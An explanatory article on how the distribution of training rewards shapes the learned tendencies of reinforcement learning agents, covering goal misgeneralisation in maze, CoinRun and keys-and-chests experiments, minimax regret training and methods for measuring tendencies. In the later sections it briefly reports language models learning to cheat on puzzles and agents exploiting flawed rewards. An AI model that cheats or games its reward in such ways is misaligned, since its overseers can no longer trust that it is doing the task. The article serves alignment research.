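# How the distribution of training rewards shapes what reinforcement learning agents tend to do

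## What a learned tendency is and how reward acts on it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, and the environment returns a number, called the reward, that rates the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. Engineers have used this method for game-playing programs and robot controllers, and developers of language models now rely on it in the later stages of training. Several different habits can earn the same reward in training, so someone who looks only at the reward cannot tell which of them the agent has learned.

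A small, much-studied example is a simulated mouse in a maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to steer the mouse to a piece of cheese. One network was trained only on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right, and by the end of training the mouse reached it practically every time. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) then studied that network in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. When the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, it took the cheese in about 71% of mazes. In others it walked past the turning to the cheese and continued to the corner, and in a few it reached neither.

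So training left the mouse with at least two tendencies, and which one guides it depends on the maze. The rewards may have determined how strong each tendency became, since the mouse was rewarded for moving up and to the right in thousands of episodes. The network may also have determined this, because it may learn a direction of travel more easily than a small patch of yellow, whatever the rewards are. Both explanations have some merit, as a few definitions and one calculation will show.

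### Terms

A policy is the trained function that turns what an agent observes into probabilities of actions. An episode is one run, here through one maze, that ends when the mouse gets the cheese or runs out of time. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard aim as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards over an episode. The network's only input is a picture of the maze, so reward can influence the mouse's behaviour only by changing the network's weights, the millions of adjustable numbers that determine what the policy does.

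Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define several other terms precisely in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A level is one layout of the environment, and the training distribution gives the probability that each level appears in training. A proxy goal requires much the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training levels but very different behaviour in some new ones. For example, "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent stays competent in new levels but acts as if it were pursuing the proxy.

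"Learned tendency" is a more modest term than "goal". It means a disposition to act towards some feature or place, and its strength is how often it wins when it conflicts with another. The term implies nothing about whether the network contains a plan or a representation of an aim. (Shard theory, one account of how agents come to have values, goes further and treats such context-dependent influences as the building blocks.)

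Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one solution over others that fit the training rewards equally well. The network's architecture and the training algorithm both contribute to it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain that two settings of the weights can both perform well in training but differ afterwards, and that which one training reaches depends on inductive bias and on chance effects such as the random starting weights (the initialisation). The initialisation is strictly part of the inductive bias, but it is useful to treat it separately because an experimenter can vary it alone by rerunning the training from a different random start.

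### Five senses of "reward distribution"

"The distribution of rewards" can refer to at least five properties of the rewards, so saying that it shaped an agent is vague without specifying which one.

The first is *place*. When Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the same corner square, the trained mouse ignored cheese elsewhere. As they widened the region where cheese could appear, the mouse got better at finding randomly placed cheese, but it kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

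*Features* are the properties that accompany reward. In another maze, the target was always a yellow diagonal line, so every reward came with both the color yellow and the line shape. *Frequency* is the share of training in which a kind of situation occurs. A clear example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level and agents learn to run right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced their tendency to run past it.

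*Size* is how much each success or failure counts. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an apple is worth +1 and a collision with a monster −1. Relative sizes matter more than absolute ones because many training set-ups, including the one for the mouse, rescale rewards automatically. In those set-ups, multiplying every reward by ten would change little.

The last factor is the *order* of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one coloured shape and then, in many cases, a second one. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two targets shared a feature, swapping the stages could significantly change the final preferences.

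These properties are hard to vary one at a time. For example, widening the region where the cheese can appear changes where the reward is placed, but it also means that the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge in more mazes.

### The policy-gradient update

The mouse, the coin-runner and Brown and Young's agents all learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of a family of policy-gradient algorithms. PPO adds safeguards against overlarge steps, but the core of the family is a single line:

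change in weights = learning rate × advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The gradient is the direction in weight space that most quickly makes the chosen action more probable in that situation. The advantage is how much better things went than expected, which in the simplest version is the reward that followed the action minus a baseline. The action becomes more likely next time if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the three factors to Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm, whose name is an acronym that lists them.

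Subtracting a baseline serves mostly to reduce noise. Murphy shows that a baseline that depends only on the situation leaves the average update unchanged, and that the usual choice is the expected return from that situation. In PPO, a second output of the network, the critic, learns to estimate this return. The critic can itself be wrong. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that it gave high values to the end of the level, and that the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. Whether an outcome counts as "better than expected" therefore depends on an estimate that is itself learned in training.

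One step by hand makes the rule concrete. Take a fork with two paths and suppose the policy assigns each a logit, a raw score that it converts into a probability. Both logits start at 0, so both probabilities are 0.5. The mouse goes right and earns a reward of 1 against a baseline of 0.5, which makes the advantage 0.5. For this kind of policy, the gradient of the log-probability is one minus the probability for the chosen action's logit (here 0.5), and minus the probability for the other's (here −0.5). With a learning rate of 1:

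- right: 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25
- left: 1 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25

The gap between the logits is now 0.5, and the probability of going right rises from 0.5 to about 0.62.

The rule includes the agent's actions but not the reasons for them. It made "right" more likely, but whether the agent learned to move towards the cheese or towards the corner depends on which weights changed.

### When two tendencies recommend the same action

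In a toy version of the mouse example, the policy has one weight for cheese and one for the corner, both starting at zero. A path's logit is the cheese weight times how strongly the network registers cheese in that direction, plus the corner weight times how strongly it registers the corner there. Suppose the network registers cheese at strength 1 and the corner at strength 2. This difference represents a difference in salience, which is how readily a given network comes to rely on a feature that accompanies reward.

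At the first fork, both the cheese and the corner are on the right. The mouse goes right and earns 1 against a baseline of 0.5, as before. Each weight now changes in proportion to its input, so the cheese weight becomes 0.25 and the corner weight 0.5. Multiplied by the same inputs again, the cheese contributes 0.25 to the logit and the corner contributes 1.0. The corner is twice as salient as the cheese but now has four times the influence. The reward did not create this difference, because it was the same for both. If the next fork has the cheese on the left and the corner on the right, the mouse will take the cheese path with a probability of only 0.32. If the network had registered both equally, the probability would be 0.5.

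When two tendencies lead to the same action, the update strengthens both, in proportions that depend on the network. More training of the same kind does not resolve this credit ambiguity. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "non-distinguishing" when every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Such levels never provide a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. Distinguishing levels do, but the signal is weak when they are rare. If returns run from 0 to 1 and only one level in a thousand has the cheese outside the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 of average return. Training that stops slightly short of the optimum could therefore end with that policy. Their result concerns what is possible and deliberately leaves out inductive bias, so it does not estimate how likely training is to produce an agent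 that pursues the proxy.

Reward can reinforce a tendency to seek something that is never itself rewarded. In the monster world of Shah and colleagues, shields carry no reward but protect the agent from monsters. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. The agent had eaten apples in training and been rewarded for them, so it had the information needed to distinguish the goal of collecting apples from that of collecting shields. But always preferring shields worked well enough in 25-step episodes that the rewards did little to change that preference.

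Success makes the problem worse because it removes the advantage. In the one-step example, suppose the baseline tracks the expected reward, which equals the probability of taking the rewarded path. The first step moved the logit by 0.25. The same reward moves it by 0.01 when the probability is 0.9, and by 0.0001 when it is 0.99. Once every episode succeeds, the agent has almost nothing left to learn from, so whatever split between cheese and corner existed by then mostly stays.

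Real training keeps a little pressure on agents to reach rewards quickly. The mouse's set-up discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour of ten steps reduces the return by about 1%. With cheese anywhere in a 5×5 block, a mouse that visits the corner before the cheese can lose some return this way. The corner tendency could therefore guide the mouse across most of the maze, while the cheese tendency is reinforced for shortening the route over the last few squares. This is an inference from the set-up, but it would fit a mouse that has both tendencies and takes cheese more readily when the cheese lies near the corner.

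### Shares and interactions

Langosco and colleagues wrote that, when the environment is varied and a proxy is available, goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on inductive bias. Their coin experiment also shows that a small change in the rewards can have a large effect. Both can be true because each update is the product of the advantage, which depends on the rewards, and a gradient, which depends on the network. The rewards also affect the update through the choice of which situations offer any reward.

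For example, in one more episode, the toy mouse reaches a fork where the cheese and the corner are in opposite directions. It takes the cheese path and earns a reward of 1. The baseline is again the expected reward at that fork.

| How strongly the network registers the corner | Probability of choosing cheese before this episode | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as cheese) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

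The same reward adds 0.12 in the first network and 0.51 in the second, so how much it contributes depends on the network. In the second network the reward is less expected and acts on a stronger input, so the corner weight falls further. The episode also reverses the effect of salience. A more salient corner weakens the pull to the cheese before the episode and strengthens it afterwards. The learning rate of 1 exaggerates these effects; the real mouse trained at 0.0005.

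The order of training targets matters in a similar way. Brown and Young found that when a feature of the first target reappears in the second, the agent's preference for it strengthens, while its preference for the second target's new feature grows much less than it otherwise would. The vanishing advantage may explain this. An agent that already heads for crosses will do well from the start when the new target is a red cross, so little unexpected reward is left to build a preference for red. The first stage of rewards has in effect become part of the initialisation for the second, and an experimenter who first saw the agent at that point would attribute the effects of the earlier rewards to the network.

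Which features are most salient also varies between agents. At test, the mouse trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young's agents, which also used convolutional networks and navigated mazes, tended to follow shape over colour. The rewards in the yellow-line maze taught the mouse to approach yellow lines, but they could not have distinguished colour from shape, because both were present at every success.

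Researchers can still ask how much of the variation in a tendency is associated with the rewards and how much with the network, as long as they state the range over which each one varied. A laboratory that tries ten reward schemes on one architecture will correctly find that rewards explain nearly all the variation, while one that trains ten architectures on a single reward scheme will correctly find that the network explains nearly all of it.

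## How to vary the rewards so that two goals come apart

To find out what the rewards contribute, a researcher can run a sweep, which means training a series of agents with the same architecture, algorithm and number of steps but slightly different reward distributions. The researcher then tests all the agents in the same situations, which were absent from training and in which the intended goal and a proxy call for different actions. The results can be graphed as the strength of the proxy tendency against the amount of variation in the rewards. A flat line means that changing the rewards made no difference over the range tried, while a falling line shows how much experience contradicting the proxy it took to weaken the tendency.

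### Choosing the goals and the steps

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for the set-up. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn real skills, since otherwise it memorises a sequence of moves and fails in new levels. A proxy for the intended goal must also be available. They expect agents to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxies depend on simpler features or because they bring success more often.

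An environment can meet these conditions on paper and still fail, because agents find strategies that nobody planned for. One participant in *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, an online discussion, recalled that the monster world described earlier needed a lot of adjustment before it gave clean results. In one version, the agent learned to run around the grid avoiding the monsters. It could do without shields and had no reason to value them, so that version could not make collecting shields compete with collecting apples.

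The proxy also needs to be specific. A CoinRun agent that goes to the end of the level might be moving right or heading for the tall wall there. A sweep that only counts arrivals at the end cannot distinguish between these goals, so Langosco and colleagues needed further tests to decide in favour of moving right.

The steps should range from no distinguishing levels to only distinguishing levels. An agent trained on none gives a baseline for the proxy tendency, and one trained only on them gives a realistic top score, which can be well below 100% because some randomly generated mazes wall off the cheese. In between, steps that grow by a constant factor (0.1%, 1%, 10%) are usually more informative than evenly spaced ones, since most of the change may happen in the first few percent. Some properties of the rewards can't be varied by degree. Brown and Young varied the order of training targets,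 so they had to compare whole training histories.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for touching the coin, which gives 10 points and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was at a random accessible spot instead of against the right-hand wall. They counted cases where the agent died or got stuck, and so lacked the skill to finish, separately from cases where it had the skill but the wrong goal, missing a randomly placed coin and carrying on to the end. The large improvement mentioned earlier, when 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, was a drop in missed coins, and higher shares helped further.

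The standard training set had 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000 levels, and the agent could meet each of them many times over 200 million training steps. The sweep therefore shows that a small share of levels can be enough when training is long, but not that a few examples are enough.

It is also hard to estimate how often an agent that ignores the coin would get it, because such an agent still runs into coins on its way right. Langosco and colleagues estimated this by counting how often an agent would have hit an invisible coin. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end of the level missed fewer coins than this baseline predicts. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the standard training and used a cruder baseline, a program that only moves or jumps to the right. Over 50,000 test levels, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the program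 in 55.50%. The gap is too large to be explained by which levels were sampled, but it need not have anything to do with the coin, since the trained agent is also better at staying alive. Armstrong and colleagues watched it jump endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. They also built an agent that did go back for the coin, and it scored 71.70%. A change of goal that is obvious on video therefore moved the score by less than 13 percentage points, so a sweep that plots only coins collected will make large changes in tendency look small.

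The maze sweep varied place instead of frequency. The cheese appeared at random within a square region at the top right, and Langosco and colleagues widened the region from size 1 to size 16 before testing each mouse with cheese anywhere. They found it somewhat surprising that the mice relied on location until the region was quite large, and it looks even stranger next to the coin result. If every square in the region is equally likely, a 2×2 region already puts the cheese outside the exact corner in 75% of levels, and a 5×5 region does so in 96%. Why would 2% of contrary levels do so much in one game and 96% do so little in the other? A likely answer is that the contrary levels in the maze cost the proxy very little, and the theory below makes it possible to put numbers on this. (The region agents also lend themselves to statistical analysis of when a mouse chooses the cheese, which belongs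 with the measurement of tendencies.)

In the keys-and-chests maze, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The reward rule stays the same throughout, but training levels have twice as many chests as keys, and test levels have twice as many keys as chests. When keys are scarce, collecting every key is nearly the same as maximising reward. In the test, half the keys are useless, yet the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. The experiment compares only two ratios, so it shows that the ratio matters but not how much it must change to separate the two goals.

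### When a nearly optimal agent can have the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a theorem. It needs four quantities, with returns scaled to run from 0 to 1:

- α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and all the others are non-distinguishing.
- β is the same share among the levels the agent meets after training.
- C is the loss at stake. In every distinguishing level, some policy that is perfect by the standard of the proxy falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal.
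- ε is the tolerance. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the theory assumes only that it ends with some policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

According to the theorem, if α is at most ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls more than β × C short of the best return there.

The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy in every level. In non-distinguishing levels, the policy loses nothing, by definition. In distinguishing levels, it sacrifices the intended goal and loses at most 1, the whole range of returns. Its average loss over training is therefore at most α × 1, which is no more than ε.

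Suppose ε is 0.01 and the proxy policy loses 0.8 on every distinguishing level. If 0.5% of training levels are distinguishing, its average training loss is 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004, which is within the tolerance. If every level is distinguishing after deployment, the same policy loses 0.8. The tolerance excludes this policy only when α, the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing, exceeds 0.01 / 0.8 = 0.0125. The theorem guarantees such a policy only up to α = 0.01, because it allows for losses as large as 1.

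Excluding this policy does not exclude every policy with some attachment to the proxy. One that follows the proxy in half of the distinguishing levels loses half as much. The largest fraction of them in which a permitted policy can follow the proxy is ε / (α × C), up to a maximum of 1:

| Share of distinguishing levels in training (α) | Average loss of the full proxy policy | Fraction of distinguishing levels in which a permitted policy can follow the proxy |
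|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.004 | all |
| 0.0125 | 0.010 | all |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 62.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 12.5% |

The tolerance alone therefore predicts a gradual decline in the worst case, not a sudden one. It also allows for agents that do well nearly everywhere but have blind spots, positions where they do badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found blind spots in some mouse agents when they tested them on one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions.

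The same arithmetic may explain the maze-region result. A mouse can satisfy "go to the corner" and then walk on to the cheese. If the extra distance is eight steps, discounting reduces its return by about 0.8%. A tolerance of 1% permits that policy even when every training level is distinguishing. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin usually loses the whole reward, since it never turns back. Whether a policy is permitted depends on how often the goals conflict multiplied by how much return the agent loses when they do. Widening a small region makes conflicts much more frequent but barely increases the loss from each one. The tolerance in Langosco and colleagues' training runs is unknown, so this is only a plausible reading of their result.

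The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible. Which of the permitted policies training finds depends on inductive bias, as one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments shows. The agent was trained in a maze with cheese and a dish, usually in the same place. When the network's input had one layer for the position of each, ordinary training was fairly robust to misgeneralisation even when distinguishing levels were rare. Using six identical layers for the dish made it much more susceptible. The rewards and the shares of distinguishing levels were the same throughout, so the share at which an agent gives up a proxy does not depend on the rewards alone.

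### Letting an adversary choose the levels

If the trouble is that distinguishing levels are rare, a natural remedy is to find them and train on them more. A designer who knew the proxy in advance could do this by hand. Minimax regret training is meant for designers who do not. It rests on this quantity:

regret of a policy in a level = best return possible in that level − the policy's return in that level

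A second program, the adversary, searches for levels in which the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those. The aim is to minimize the policy's worst regret over all levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes this as a two-player game with a guarantee that, under certain conditions on the reward, the agent can solve every solvable level once neither player can improve.

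In the worked example, the proxy policy's average loss shrank with α, but its regret on a distinguishing level is 0.8 however rare such levels are. The adversary will pick those levels, so the policy will far exceed a regret tolerance of 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this more generally. When the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere, so any policy within ε of the minimax optimum has a regret of at most ε on every level. Its return on the intended goal is therefore within ε of the best possible on any later mixture of levels.

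The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce distinguishing levels and the reward in those levels is correct. The reward's correctness is doubtful in unusual cases, where designers are likely to make mistakes. When the agent cannot see the whole level, even the best policy may have some regret that training cannot remove. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once the agent has reached its regret bound everywhere, the adversary offers only levels where regret cannot be reduced further, and learning can stall.

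Regret is better for this purpose than low return. An impossible maze has a low return but zero regret, since no agent could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried adversaries that selected levels with low returns. In most runs, walls cut off the cheese in around 80% of the levels these adversaries stored, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

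For the main comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on a 13×13 grid: cheese usually in the top-left corner, cheese usually on the dish, and keys and chests. In keys and chests, approximately non-distinguishing levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied α from 0.001% to 10% and added 0% and 100% as reference points. They then tested every agent on newly generated distinguishing levels.

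The baseline method, domain randomisation, trains on every level it draws from the fixed mixture. The two regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 levels and train on those with the highest estimated regret. Robust prioritised level replay can only reuse levels that the mixture has produced. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, so one rare level can lead to many similar ones. To estimate regret, both methods need an estimate of the best possible return on a level. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. As an idealised alternative, the researchers computed the true maximum with a graph algorithm.

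| Game | Domain randomisation stopped misgeneralising at | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 10% | all robust at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | about 1% | robust at shares where domain randomisation failed |
| Keys and chests | about 10% | ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation with the practical estimate |

ACCEL with the true maximum was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The poor result with keys and chests may have occurred because distinguishing levels contain few chests, so the agent seldom scores well in them by chance. The best recorded return is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too low, and the adversary passes over these levels. The extra freedom to edit levels made this worse.

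When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, the stores had none to reuse, and the edits in the main experiments could not create any. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even at a share of zero. With these methods, α describes only the mixture on offer, and the agent trains on a much higher share of distinguishing levels. Anyone who compares the methods as evidence about reward should therefore plot the share the agent trained on.

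Longer training also helped. In the cheese-on-a-dish task with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since more training should reduce ε. But with a lower share of distinguishing levels, domain randomisation did not perform as well even after 1.5 billion steps as most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

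### How a sweep can mislead

Changing the rewards nearly always changes something else. A coin in the middle of a level ends the episode early, so an agent that trains on many such levels gets less practice at the later obstacles. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments with keys and chests, agents that trained only on levels with many keys did poorly on levels with many chests. They had never seen such levels, so their poor performance is little evidence of what they were pursuing. To guard against this confusion, the researchers also scored every agent on non-distinguishing levels and checked that agents with a low score on distinguishing levels were succeeding at the proxy there. In the two cheese games, all the agents remained competent on non-distinguishing levels, which supports the interpretation that the low scores came from the agents' goals and not from a lack of skill.

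The amount of training can also be a hidden variable, because adding contrary examples to the old ones gives the agent more data as well as different data. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies language models that learn to cheat on number puzzles, avoided this by replacing honest demonstrations with cheating ones. Cheating made up 5, 10 or 20% of the set, while the set size (2,000 examples) and the training budget stayed fixed. The share of cheating strongly affected how the models behaved in later reinforcement learning. This experiment varied the policy that reward training started from, not the reward, but the same design can be applied directly to rewards.

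Differences in difficulty can distort a comparison even when the shares match exactly. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and let it search the web or run Python code. They attached an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions in some runs and to all the mathematics problems in others. When the cue had been attached to factual questions, the model learned to search needlessly if the same cue appeared on a mathematics problem. Cues on mathematics problems had little comparable effect on its use of Python. But the model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics hardly moved. The model learned little in mathematics, so it had little new behavior to associate with the cue. A comparison of the two conditions that ignored this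 would wrongly attribute the difference to the cues.

Testing too few levels of a correlation can hide how its effect changes between them. Yang and colleagues also varied the percentage of questions with one cue, an instruction about the format of the answer, that were factual. At 100, 90 and 80%, the cue raised needless searches on a set of mathematics problems by 21.7, 12.1 and 11.7 percentage points. At 70, 60 and 50%, the increases were 0.0, 1.4 and 2.1 points, close to those in models trained without the cue. There appears to be a threshold between 70 and 80%, but a straight line would have seemed a reasonable guess if they had tested only 50 and 100%.

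The cue kept much of its influence even when a fifth of the training examples contradicted it, whereas in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change the agent's behavior considerably. Part of the reason may again be that following the cue didn't necessarily reduce the model's reward. The model was rewarded for a correct final answer, and it could search needlessly, ignore the result and still answer correctly.

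Yang and colleagues then subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, and the needless searches almost disappeared. It is not obvious how this change in reward size had that effect. In those runs, the cue had never appeared on a mathematics problem during training, so the penalty could not have applied to the behaviour that the test measured. Perhaps it made the model search less in general.

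A sweep of reward size would need several steps, and it would have to change the size of one reward relative to another. For instance, cheese in the corner could always be worth 1 while cheese elsewhere was worth 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The theory treats a loss of 0.2 in 5% of levels and a loss of 0.8 in 1.25% of levels as equivalent, since both average 0.01. A sweep that varied the size and frequency of the loss but held their product constant would test whether training responds to such losses in the same way. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) varied properties of the reward function and found that both the density of rewards and their agreement with the true objective significantly affected how often agents exploited flaws in the reward. Exploiting a flawed reward is a different failure from pursuing a proxy under a correct one, though, and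 an overall effect across many games does not show how the exploit rate changes as each property varies. The detector that counted the exploits was also wrong in about a fifth of the cases it flagged.

Measuring the tendency before reward training begins helps show what the training changed. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) describes a model, trained by reinforcement learning to rate the quality of images, that was already sensitive to irrelevant cues at the start. When the cues were unrelated to the correct ratings, training almost removed this sensitivity, reducing the shifts they caused in its scores to below 0.01. When the cues predicted the ratings, the shifts grew to more than 1.3. Training with uninformative cues had undone an existing habit, but someone who saw only the final models might conclude that it had no effect.

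Another weakness of the apparent threshold in Yang and colleagues' sweep is that they did only one training run at each step. They found the same drop between 80 and 70% on another set of mathematics problems, but they tested the same six models, so one unusual run could still explain the drop. Suppose that one run in five is unusual by chance. The probability of at least one unusual result in six runs is then 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, and an unusual run next to a normal one can look like a threshold. Several runs per step with different random seeds would settle this, provided that the graph shows each agent's result separately. An average of 50% could come from eight agents that each follow the proxy half the time, or from four that always follow it and four that never do.

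## How to measure the strength of a tendency

Each point on the graph of a sweep is one agent's score, so the sweep is only as reliable as the scoring method. The simplest method is to put the agent in situations where two tendencies conflict and count how often it follows each one. Researchers can also look for features of the situation that predict which tendency the agent will follow, or search inside the network for the parts that produce the choice. They have tried all three methods on the mouse trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 block, and the results are not fully consistent.

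### Conflict tests

In a typical maze, the paths to the cheese and to the corner are the same for much of the way, and steps along this shared path are not evidence for either tendency. The agent's choice is informative at the decision square, where the two paths split. These mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares, and a maze has at most one decision square. Some mazes have none because the cheese lies on the way to the corner.

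Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes without a decision square. They also discarded those with cheese in the top-right 5×5 block, to test behaviour outside the training conditions. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

That percentage is a fair measure of the cheese tendency's strength, but only for that mixture of mazes. A mouse that takes the cheese in 95% of small mazes and 50% of large ones would score 72.5% on an even mixture, but 59% if only a fifth of the mazes were small. Comparisons between agents therefore need the same test mazes, or at least the same mixture. The remaining 28.6% does not measure only the corner tendency, because it includes some runs in which the mouse reached neither place.

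The count also covers whole runs, in which each of the mouse's moves is drawn at random from the policy's probabilities. If each step carried a 1% chance of straying for good, a mouse that had chosen the cheese would reach it 95% of the time from 5 steps away but only 74% of the time from 30. The count would therefore understate the mouse's tendency to choose distant cheese. Recording the probability of the first step towards the cheese at the decision square avoids this problem, and the experiments inside the network mostly used that measure.

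Agents sometimes win by accident, so the count also needs a chance baseline, like the invisible coin in CoinRun. Decision squares reduce the problem, since a mouse that always heads for the corner will turn away from the cheese, but a mouse that chose between the two paths at random would still take the cheese path half the time. To get the equivalent baseline in the maze, researchers can delete the cheese from the picture and check how often the mouse still takes the same path.

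A fork tests a single choice between two options, which suits a mouse in a maze. When there are more than two possible targets, researchers can combine the results of many two-way choices into preference scores. More complex environments may require much more elaborate methods. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes agents that had to explore, remember patches of food and survive in a simulated landscape. The agents developed structured exploration and a form of implicit planning, which the researchers could detect only with analysis methods inspired by neuroscience.

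### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

A mouse that misses the cheese may be heading for the corner, or it may be lost. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. The "agent" explanation is that the system was trying to reach a particular square and occasionally moved at random. The "device" explanation is that it had no destination and followed a fixed rule that chose each move based on what was directly ahead.

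The test averages the probability of the observed path over every possible goal, then over every possible rule. If the first average is higher, the path counts as goal-directed. On this definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when paths in a new environment are on average goal-directed but earn little reward.

To see why the comparison works, suppose that a tenth of an agent's moves are random choices among four directions. At each step, it moves towards its goal with probability 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925. If we assume the right goal, a ten-step route that is the only shortest one has a probability of 0.925¹⁰, or about 0.46. A device responds only to whether the cell ahead is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. It makes the same move whenever the cell ahead is empty, so it can reproduce a route with turns in open ground only if its random moves happen to match.

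Langosco and colleagues tried the test on a 20×20 grid with four types of trajectory:

| Type | What the trajectory looks like | Probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Shortest path to the usual place, although the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Loss of capability | Random steps from an unfamiliar start, unless it happens on the memorised route | 0.0674 |
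| Robust behaviour | Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The test classified all four correctly, but a script generated these paths, so the result only shows that the definition works on clean cases, not on trained networks. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a sensible set of possible goals is hard and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments. The test is also a poor measure of strength. Each possible goal was a single square, so a mouse with two competing tendencies would count as goal-directed without any indication of how they compare. For most experiments, it is more practical to check that the agent still succeeds on ordinary levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did.

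### What predicts the choice

A single percentage hides the circumstances in which the mouse prefers cheese. To find them, Mini and colleagues used logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form:

log-odds of reaching the cheese = intercept + (coefficient 1 × feature 1) + (coefficient 2 × feature 2) + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of success and the probability of failure. They are zero when success and failure are equally likely. A negative coefficient means that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as the feature increases. The researchers penalised large coefficients in a way that sets the least useful ones to exactly zero. They fitted the equation on 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest.

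The analysis started with eleven features. Ten were distances between landmarks (the cheese, the decision square, the corner square and the 5×5 block), measured both in a straight line and in steps along the maze. The eleventh was the cheese's position relative to the bottom-left of the picture. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time, and only six features were more accurate on their own. The best was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5×5 block, at 77.5%. The distances from the decision square to the corner or block did not help.

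Three of the six features formed the final equation, which was right 82.4% of the time:

| Feature | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to corner square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

So the mouse is more likely to get the cheese when the cheese is near the corner, when it is a short walk from the fork, and perhaps when it merely looks close. Always guessing "cheese" gives an error rate of 28.6%, and the equation lowers this by 11 percentage points, or nearly two fifths. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the mouse's moves are partly random.

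The coefficients cannot apply to distances measured in squares. Cheese outside the 5×5 block is at least five squares from the corner, so with an intercept of 1.355, the log-odds would be at most 1.355 − 5 × 1.405 = −5.67, a success rate under 1%. The coefficients make much more sense if each distance was standardised, that is, expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below its average. The intercept then implies that the mouse gets the cheese about 80% of the time in a maze where all three distances are average. Moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner would lower this to about 49%. Without the averages and standard deviations, the coefficients can't be used to predict what the mouse will do in a particular maze.

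### When the features overlap

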